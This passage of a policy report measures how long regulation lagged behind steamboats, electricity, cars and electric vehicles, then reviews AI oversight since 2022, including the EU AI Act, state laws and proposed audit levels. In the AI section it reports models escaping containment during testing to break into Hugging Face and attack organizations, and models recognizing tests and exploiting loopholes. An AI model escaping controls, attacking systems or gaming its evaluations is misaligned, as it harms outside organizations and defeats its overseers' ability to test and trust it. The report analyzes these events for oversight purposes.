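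The seven lags before a first binding rule average 25 years, but only aviation's was within five years of that, so the average is a poor guide to any single technology.

The first binding rule is also a poor guide to when oversight became general or effective, which took another 10 years for cars and 51 for electricity. Part of the gap for electricity comes from mixing two kinds of harm, since New York's 1884 order to bury wires was about safety and the federal acts of 1935 were about prices and finance. For fire safety alone, the National Electrical Code of 1897 would be a fair end point, which would cut the lag to a general rule from 53 years to 15.

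The lag in liability law depends just as much on the endpoint chosen. For cars, it is 20 years if measured to New York's rule on careless manufacturers and 67 years if measured to strict liability.

### How the clock changes the answer for steamboats

The lags of 22 and 36 years for the two federal steamboat laws start from the first deadly explosion, in 1816. Other starting dates are just as defensible:

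| Clock starts | To the law of 1838 | To the law of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial steamboat (1807) | 31 years | 45 years |
| First deadly explosion (1816) | 22 years | 36 years |
| Philadelphia panel proposes boiler tests (1817) | 21 years | 35 years |
| About 60 people die at Memphis (1830) | 8 years | 22 years |
| Senate committee explains why the 1838 law is failing (1840) | – | 12 years |

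The 45-year figure is the best measure of how long passengers traveled without effective protection, but the 12-year figure is better evidence of how slowly Congress acted once it knew what was wrong.

Measuring the delay in years gives 1820, when few people traveled by steamboat, the same weight as 1850. Measuring it in miles traveled can correct for this. Dividing the deaths that Langlois and colleagues counted on the western rivers by the death rates they give yields about 41 billion person-miles of travel between 1825 and 1860. About 9 percent of that travel took place before the end of 1838, the year of the first federal law, and about half before the end of 1852, the year of the first effective one.

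A lag can also be expressed as a share of the time a technology took to spread. Rough estimates put the halfway point for steamboats at about 1846, when yearly travel passed half its 1853–1860 average. They put it at 1919 for electricity, when electric motors supplied just over half of factory power, and at about 1990 for computers, when most offices had them.

| Technology | Years to halfway point | First binding rule, as a share of that time | General or effective rule, as a share |
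|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 39 | 49% | 115% |
| Electricity | 37 | 5% | 143% |
| Computers | 36 | 133% | 178% |

In all three cases the general rule came after the halfway point. These technologies spread at similar speeds, so measuring each delay as a share of the time to the halfway point ranks them much as measuring it in years does. The choice of measure matters more for a technology that spreads quickly. New York's order to bury electric wires came two years after Pearl Street opened, or 5 percent of the way to the halfway point. More than half of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release, so a two-year delay there would be about 70 percent of the way.

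### Where the time goes

Before a rule can protect anyone, somebody must notice the harm, a legislature must usually pass a law, officials must write detailed rules, and an agency must find staff to enforce them. Each stage can be short or very long. Computer scientists noticed the Morris worm within hours, but 19 years passed between the start of the British asbestos industry and the first inspector's warning. Congress passed a drug safety law one year after the sulfanilamide deaths but took 22 years to pass a steamboat safety law.

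The best figures are for how long it takes to write rules. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), an audit for Congress, examined 58 major standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, with a range of 15 months to about 19 years. On average, 39 of those months came after OSHA published a proposal, so more than half of the time went into research and drafting.

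The reported average is probably too low, because it includes only finished standards. OSHA had been working on a standard for silica dust since 1997 and one for the metal beryllium since 2000, and neither was finished when GAO reported in 2012.

Deadlines seem to shorten the delay. Nine of the 58 standards had a timetable set by Congress or a court, and these took an average of 55 months. The figures imply an average of about 100 months for the other 49. But Congress had exempted at least three of the nine from steps such as public comment, and judges and legislators may set deadlines mainly for hazards that officials already understand.

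Adopting private standards is faster still. The 1970 law that created OSHA gave it two years to adopt existing industry standards without its usual procedures, and OSHA based hundreds of requirements on about 200 of them. GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since, despite decades of new machinery. A regulator can save years this way, but it still needs a procedure for updating the standards it adopts.

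Car safety rules have also been slow. Laws passed in 2012 and 2015 required the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to write 22 substantial rules. GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) found that NHTSA had finished six by April 2022 and had not started three. The finished rules with deadlines were about five months to nearly six years late.

The reasons for delay varied. A rule on side-impact tests for child seats had taken more than ten years, partly because researchers needed a new crash-test dummy. A rule on notifying owners of recalls electronically stalled when priorities changed, and some of the staff were busy with a recall of tens of millions of airbags. The rule on seat belts for long-distance buses went faster because NHTSA had done most of the research before Congress asked for it.

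By December 2024 NHTSA had completed 38 of 57 required rules, including some from a 2021 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). GAO's earlier count left out rules that involved no substantive policy decision, so comparing the two could overstate the improvement. The breakdown in NHTSA (2024) is more informative. It shows that 4 of the 21 rules required in 2012 were still unfinished 12 years later.

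Staffing can also shrink. NHTSA had 790 employees in 2024 and reportedly 554 in January 2026, 30 percent fewer. Some members of Congress have said the agency lacks the resources to write rules on time.

### Electric cars: nine years, not twenty

NHTSA issued the first American safety standard for electric vehicles in September 2000, less than nine years after the first notice in December 1991 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, 2000). The standard took effect in December 2001 (NHTSA, 2001). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) reports a delay of nearly 20 years, from the 1991 notice to a final standard in 2010. But the 2010 rule only amended the 2000 standard, as NHTSA explained in a later notice.

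NHTSA spent much of those nine years finding out what to require. In November 1992 it decided it knew too little to propose a standard. The next year it crashed two converted electric cars into a barrier at 48 kilometers per hour. Their batteries spilled 17.7 and 10.4 liters of fluid, and electricity arced under the hood of one car. In 1995 it tested four more cars, and the one with liquid-filled batteries leaked about 50 liters.

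In February 1996 the Society of Automotive Engineers, a private body, published a recommended practice that allowed no spillage inside the passenger compartment and at most five liters outside it. NHTSA did not propose similar limits until October 1998. Ford and DaimlerChrysler told the agency that the standard would add no cost for ordinary cars, because they could check for leaks during crash tests they already had to run.

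The lag is even shorter when measured from the start of sales. General Motors began leasing its EV1 electric car in the mid-1990s, and the binding standard came roughly five years later. NHTSA had started work before there was much of a market. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; FMVSS No. 305a Electric-Powered Vehicles* (2024) replaced that first standard.

### Whether agencies are slowing down

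One explanation for the pacing problem is that agencies write rules more slowly than they used to. Legal scholars often cite the example of NHTSA, drawing on 1980s research by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst. Mashaw and Harfst found that the agency issued 90 percent of its safety rules before 1974, and argued that it retreated from rulemaking after losing three court cases in 1972. One court rejected a rule on airbags and other automatic restraints because NHTSA had not described the crash-test dummy precisely enough. The agency then relied more on ordering recalls of defective cars.

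Coglianese disputes this account. NHTSA's safety rules grew from 218 pages in 1976 to 572 in 2002, and their inflation-adjusted yearly cost per car rose from $268 in 1968–1978 to $760 in 1991–2001. He also cites a study of federal rules from 1983 to 2006, which found that agencies facing a lot of litigation wrote rules somewhat faster than others. Page counts and costs are crude measures, because an agency can add pages to old rules without dealing with new hazards, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that NHTSA gave up writing rules.

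OSHA's standards took an average of 70 months to finish in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. The agency finished 24 standards in the 1980s but only ten in the 2000s, so it may have become less productive even though the average time per standard did not rise steadily.

### Why the next technology could fall outside the range

If the seven technologies were a random sample and the next one came from the same population, each of the eight would be equally likely to have the shortest or the longest lag to a first binding rule. The next technology would then have a 2 in 8 chance of falling outside the range of the other seven. Even under this generous assumption, a forecast of 2 to 70 years would be wrong a quarter of the time.

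Historians write about technologies that caused famous disasters or led to famous laws, so the cases behind these estimates are not a random sample. Technologies that never got a rule tend to be left out, which makes typical lags look too short. If six of ten dangerous technologies got rules after 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years, and the other four still had none after 60, the median lag is 35 years for the six but between 50 and 60 for all ten. The correction should include only technologies that needed rules, since the lack of a rule is not a delay if none was needed.

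The cases also affect each other. A federal safety law for cars took 70 years, but electric cars got a federal notice before General Motors had leased its first EV1, because the car regulator already existed. The nine years that NHTSA took are evidence of how long an established agency with legal powers and a crash-test program takes to act, but weak evidence of how long a country needs to create such an agency.

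Existing agencies can also hold a technology back with rules written for an older one. From 2016, drivers in Europe could buy cars with cameras and screens instead of side mirrors. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that in 2022 such cars were still unavailable in the United States, where the standard was written for mirrors.

The lag to a first binding rule shows no clear trend over time. In order of starting date, the lags are 19, 2, 70, 23, 12, 48 and 3 years. Recombinant DNA had one of the shortest lags, but the computer, only 19 years older, had one of the longest.

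The time firms take to reorganize is a poor substitute for this missing evidence. Factory owners delayed rebuilding for electric motors because their old plants still made money, whereas Congress delayed the steamboat law for political reasons. Insurers wrote wiring rules about forty years before electricity produced large productivity gains, and Congress regulated interstate power prices more than a decade after those gains began, so knowing when firms reorganized would not have helped anyone predict either date.

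### The case that law is not simply behind

Some scholars think the idea of a lag is misleading. Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's program on science, technology and society, rejects the view that law inevitably follows technology, according to the Oxford Undergraduate Law Podcast's *Science, Technology, and the Law*. An abstract for the 2025–26 Clarendon Law Lectures at the University of Oxford describes the alternative view that law and science together shape what people consider possible and desirable.

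*How the State Built This AI Moment*, a 2023 essay by Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm in The New Atlantis, credits Jasanoff with the phrase "law-lag narrative" and applies her criticism to AI. Governments had been publishing AI strategies since at least 2017, and in May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven research institutes. Doezema and Frahm argue that officials who helped create a technology should not describe it as a runaway horse. They think that people who treat regulation as a race to catch up avoid asking whether they want the technology at all.

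The history of electric cars supports part of this argument. NHTSA attributed their return in the 1990s mainly to clean-air law, which pushed manufacturers to sell vehicles with no exhaust. The US government also built the first reactors, and the Supreme Court opened New York's waters to competing steamboats in 1824. Each came before the first federal safety rules written for that technology. But a government can promote a technology and still be slow to inspect it. Steamboat passengers in 1845 faced badly inspected boilers, whether or not the government had helped the boats spread.

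Jasanoff's work also suggests a reason to distrust short lags. *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), which she wrote with Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, criticizes the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. The scientists concentrated on microbes escaping from laboratories. They left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, which later led to long conflicts over genetically modified crops. Institutions added more oversight in the following decades, including ethics research and special committees for stem cells. The three-year lag for recombinant DNA is therefore accurate for laboratory accidents but not for everything the technology made possible.

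Lyria Bennett Moses's objection concerns existing law. Only one of the four kinds of legal problem she identifies involves a missing law. She accepts that the image of law catching up contains "an important insight," but warns against treating law and technology as two objects at measurable points on a track. A table of new statutes leaves out how existing law adapts, so it overstates how long people lived without any law. By 1858, for example, American lawyers had two treatises on railroad law, which dealt with property, injuries and lost livestock.

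Existing law could apply to a new technology and still work badly. Factory workers could sue from the beginning, but the fellow-servant rule protected their employers. *Law Proofing the Future* goes further than Bennett Moses and argues that special laws for new technologies protect established companies and discourage experiments. The American rule on car mirrors is a reasonable example of this danger. The steamboat law of 1852 is a strong counterexample. Explosions fell sharply after it, while the right to sue had done little for passengers.

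The general law can also include a regulator's broad powers. NHTSA can require a recall for a dangerous defect even if no detailed standard covers the part and nobody has been hurt. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that this power suits self-driving cars, whose software can change within days. But somebody must first recognize the defect, so recalls shorten the time spent writing rules more than the time spent noticing harm.

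### A proposal to measure the lag as it happens

Historians have to reconstruct these delays afterward. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes measuring them while a technology is spreading. He writes about embodied AI, which means robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world, and is mainly concerned with its effects on work. He separates three delays:

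- **Observational lag** is the time until officials have reliable information about where firms are using the machines and how work is changing.
- **Institutional lag** is the time from a verified warning sign to a substantive response.
- **Distributive lag** is the time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or local employment until help reaches the people affected.

Suppose warehouses install robots in January 2027, and reliable figures show in January 2029 that workers are losing hours. The government opens a formal review in January 2030 and pays for retraining from January 2031. The observational lag is two years, the institutional lag one year and the distributive lag two years. These add up to five years, although only four have passed, because the institutional and distributive lags both start in January 2029.

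Under Liu's rule, the delay ends only when a response changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, activates a funded program or delivers material help. A speech or a preliminary consultation does not count. He would also record how much of the industry the figures cover, since a government could respond quickly to the few warehouses it knows about and miss the rest.

Current statistics are not detailed enough for this. In 2024 the world's factories had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, but it is impossible to tell from that number which tasks the robots took over. Liu wants large users to report robots' operating hours and workers' hours on each kind of task. In his example, officials would review a warehouse company if robot hours rose by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10 percent. He chose these thresholds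 for illustration and has not tested them.

The steamboat laws expose a weakness in the stopping rule. Under that rule, the 1838 law would have ended the institutional lag because it created an enforceable duty to have boilers inspected, even though many inspectors barely looked at the boilers. Liu's broader definition requires a response that can deal with the consequences, and he recommends measuring capability as well as time. To apply that definition in 1838, officials would have needed to check whether inspectors were boarding the boats.

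## AI rules, regulators and audits since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Britain had a government institute for testing AI models eleven months later. The first American law to require independent audits of AI developers imposes that requirement from January 2028, five years and one month after ChatGPT's release.

ChatGPT's release is the usual starting point because it gave the public access to a general-purpose model, but there are good arguments for two earlier events. In September 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many researchers date the current wave of AI from that result. In June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, which gave businesses access to the language model GPT-3. The lags for steamboats, electricity, cars and business computers all start at first commercial use, so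 2020 allows the closest comparison.

| Oversight | Date | Years from ChatGPT (2022) | Years from GPT-3 (2020) | Years from the 2012 contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing institute opens | November 2023 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 11.1 |
| EU duties begin for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 12.8 |
| California's SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| European Commission can enforce the EU duties | August 2026 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
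| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | January 2027 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 14.3 |
| Illinois requires annual audits | January 2028 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The first binding rules for the seven earlier technologies took between 2 and 70 years to arrive. Counting from ChatGPT's release, the EU's duties for general-purpose models came faster than the first rule for any of those technologies except electricity. Counting from 2012, they took slightly longer than the first rules for nuclear power, but were still in the quicker half of the range. China was faster than the EU, with interim rules for generative AI services that took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

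### Government testing institutes

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The same week as the summit, the United States announced a similar institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both could start quickly because they needed no statute and a government paid for them. Much the same was true of the emergency team set up after the Morris worm. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff.

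Neither institute began with the legal power to demand access to a model, so their testing depended on developers' cooperation. Even so, Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found safety problems in models before release and that developers fixed them. In a few cases, developers also let government testers read internal documents and a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers.

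The US government went further on October 30, 2023, when an executive order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers who trained models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months later. Three days after that, he signed an order that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, directed federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI. Most new American rules for AI developers then came from the states, which adopted the same 10^26-operation threshold.

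### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, much as New York insurers wrote wiring rules before Pearl Street opened. But the proposal had no duties designed for developers of general-purpose models, which have no single use. It mainly regulated particular uses of AI. It would have banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament and the member states added duties for general-purpose model developers during negotiations that ended in December 2023.

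The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its bans applied only from February 2025 and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. These developers must document their models. If a model could cause harm on a very large scale, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk, a tenth of the American threshold.

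For the first year, the Commission could not fine a developer who ignored these duties. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines began on August 2, 2026, five years and three months after the proposal.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed most of them to December 2027. Rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, moved to August 2028. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show that they complied. Hiring software, for example, will come under the rules more than six years after the Commission proposed them.

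### The first test of the Commission's powers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In October, the European Commission asked both companies for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described these requests as an investigation by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, but no formal proceedings had begun.

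*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. On December 6 the Commission still said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings in December, they will come about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick compared with earlier regulators.

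Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. But the Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers from development. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Commission will have little power over testing before release, when the agents escaped.

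### California, New York and Illinois

California came close to requiring audits two years before Illinois will. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates also wanted mandatory audits in the California and New York laws, but neither law included them.

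New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing on changes with legislative leaders. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) says the changes lowered the penalties and replaced a test based on computing costs with one based on revenue. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

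Illinois acted faster. A state senator introduced an early version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) on February 3. Another bill with the same title, SB 315, had passed both chambers by May 29 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it on July 6. Illinois enacted the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

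Capitol News Illinois quotes Representative Daniel Didech, one of the sponsors, as arguing that government built safeguards in response to cars, electricity and air travel. Government did build them, but sometimes decades after the technology arrived.

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the first training run and 3 × 10^25 to refine the model, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. (Levi and colleagues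 give a threshold of 100 people for New York, but the amended bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) says 50.)

None of the laws sets a minimum level of safety. A state can sue a large developer for breaking the developer's own framework, but the developer decides what level of danger would make it delay a release. Twelve companies had already published or updated such frameworks in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*), so the laws mostly make an existing practice compulsory.

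One defense of this approach is that nobody knows enough yet to write universal limits. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem with early reactors, but it could refuse a license. New York and Illinois require large developers to register but cannot use the registration to reject a model as unsafe.

The reporting rules also have a gap. New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident," and California gives them 15 days. The term covers four things:

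- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It would count under California's law only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that met every part of the last definition. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under that law to report the most prominent AI safety failure of 2026.

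### From a law on paper to a working office

Britain's Factory Act of 1833 started with four inspectors, while New York's AI office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, had no full-time employee until September 2026, nine months after the governor signed the law creating it. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) also reports that the governor said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI.

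By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, also announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois gave the job to its existing emergency management agency, which can charge large developers for the cost of running the system. These fees protect the work from budget cuts but don't provide staff who understand AI models.

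| | Access to private information | Standard to check against | Maximum fine | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | What developers agree to share | Its own tests | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | The Act and a voluntary code of practice | 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information |
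| California | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | The law and the developer's framework | $1 million per violation | No known case |
| New York | Similar to California | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
| Illinois | The same, plus audit reports from 2028 | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, while a first violation in Illinois costs at most $1 million, or 0.005 percent of sales. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the same amounts for New York. A large developer could easily pay such a fine, so the state laws depend more on publicity and on companies' wish to avoid a public lawsuit.

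Victims cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law. California's law has no equivalent ban, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Only California's attorney general can seek fines under that law, but certain employees can sue if a developer punishes them for reporting a danger.

### What an audit of an AI developer would involve

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed account of how an outsider could examine a frontier AI developer. An auditor would check whether the company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. The auditor would need access to non-public information. The proposal covers only companies that develop models no more than about a year behind the best available and keep the weights private.

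The audit would cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing a model, for example to carry out cyberattacks
- a model behaving in ways nobody intended
- theft of or tampering with models and data
- harm that develops through people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

By their assessment, the California and New York laws leave out the last category. Most of the lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers concern this kind of harm, so a developer could fully comply with those laws and still face hundreds of such claims.

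Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the developer. A company might carefully restrict its public chatbot while its own engineers use a more capable model with wider permissions, or it might loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still help with it when it runs in an agent that splits the work into innocent-looking steps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, so an audit limited to released products would probably have missed the danger.

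The auditor would look at a company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Records of how the company uses its chips can reveal a large training run that it did not mention. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written release procedure when a deadline is close.

The proposal has four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion:

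| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months or longer | Some model internals, logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
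| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful, but the auditor is relying heavily on what the company says about itself, as Equity Funding's auditors did with its list of loans. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use.

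Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be possible by the middle of that year. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

The audit cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that the state laws count as a large developer.

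Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that could gain from more auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and UL Solutions, which grew out of the fire insurers' laboratory of 1894. Even so, the paper makes fairly modest claims about what an audit can detect, and warns that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers in Illinois, from January 1, 2028, to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance with the law's main section, which covers the framework and the public reports. Auditors get access to all "materials reasonably necessary," including unredacted versions of documents that are published with redactions. To protect its secrets, a developer can require auditors to read the material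 at its offices and can limit the notes they take.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied," describe any important failures, and assess its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

This kind of audit is closer to a financial audit than to a safety test. The law does not require auditors to run any tests on a model, so an auditor could conceivably just read the framework and interview the staff. In the 1960s, accountants called a similar shortcut "auditing around the computer." A competent auditor would probably want to repeat some of the developer's tests, because compliance includes making no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the auditor would still be checking whether the developer had followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

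The independence rules are also only a start. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did. Brundage and colleagues would add a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and limits on how much an auditor can depend on a single client. At level 3 and above, they want somebody other than the developer to pay. They also propose a body to check the quality of audits, as the PCAOB does for audits of public companies, but Illinois has not created one.

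The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Such standards exist for company accounts but are still at an early stage for frontier AI. MultiState notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the necessary expertise. Experienced computer auditors were still scarce 16 years after the accounting profession appointed its first task force on computers.

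### Who tests AI developers now

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, nobody was carrying out full audits of this kind. Most outside assessors had the same access to a model as an ordinary customer. They usually worked under confidential contracts, tested a model once, and depended on the developer's goodwill to be invited back. Some developers did not name the assessors they had used.

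A few efforts were more ambitious. The nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK institute on a way to test a model without the developer seeing the tests or the testers copying the model. So far it has been tried only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

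Most outside work measures what a model can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a good example. Irregular, a security company, gave OpenAI's model hacking tasks on real software and hardware and compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. (The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty ratings are only a rough guide.)

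OpenAI and its customers can learn from these results that the danger has grown, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards work, who can use the unrestricted version, or whether managers followed the company's rules before the release.

Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognize when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Inspectors who tested steamboat boilers by filling them with water did not have this problem, because being watched did not change how a boiler behaved.

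### The pace of AI and the pace of law

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the UK institute's small test network, which imitates a weakly defended company system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On December 1, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two Astra models had broken into its most difficult network in every run they completed.

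The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models could break into a well-run company. But the network was much better protected than the one in April, and the two results were no more than eight months apart.

| Rule | Signed or in force | Applies from | Wait |
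|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| Illinois incident reports | July 2026 | January 2027 | 6 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months |
| Illinois audits | July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 months |
| EU fines for general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 months |

Three of these five waits are longer than eight months, and none of the five includes the time spent passing the law. Even the fastest took more than eight months when counted from the introduction of the bill. SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, and the Illinois reporting rules will have taken 11 months from the first version of the bill. The RAISE Act will have taken nearly two years.

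This comparison makes the laws look more outdated than they are, because legislators don't have to pass a new one for each model. A duty to publish a framework and report incidents will also apply to next year's models. The 10^26 threshold is more likely to become outdated, since developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

An auditor's conclusions can go out of date well before the next annual audit. A review of OpenAI's precautions against cyberattacks completed in April 2026 would not have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, and the next audit would not have been due until April 2027. Illinois requires only an annual audit, but Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing to what is being checked: a yearly or half-yearly review for management and safety culture, a new review after each major release or serious incident, and automatic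 monitoring for settings that can change in a day.

The state offices must also recommend any changes their laws need, but New York's first report is not due until January 2028 and Illinois's not until January 2029.

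## Economic models of adopting a technology before its harms are known

A delay in oversight does more harm when people cannot give the technology up afterward. Governments moved drivers off leaded gasoline, and refrigerator makers off chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, once they decided the harm outweighed the benefit. Other technologies have been harder to replace. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) gives the examples of gasoline cars, known for decades to be dirtier than electric ones, and light-water nuclear reactors. Companies built light-water reactors because the US Navy had chosen the design for submarines, although heavy-water reactors were probably safer.

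Economists call a technology irreversible if users cannot give it up after they learn of its harm. Irreversibility can be a reason to adopt a technology slowly, but how slowly depends on whether people can learn about its dangers without using it.

### The case for waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy with many sectors, each of which uses either an old, safe technology or a new one that improves faster. At some point a "disaster" may reveal that the new technology is harmful. From then on, every sector still using it causes damage each year. Some sectors can switch back, but others cannot. Schools, for example, might be unable to stop students from using language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

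Waiting provides information about whether a technology will cause a disaster, because each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose people initially think there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, their estimate falls to about 8 percent.

Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if:

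α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

- *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies. A sector produces *Q*ₒ a year with the old one and α*Q*ₙ with the new one.
- α is the new technology's advantage in that sector.
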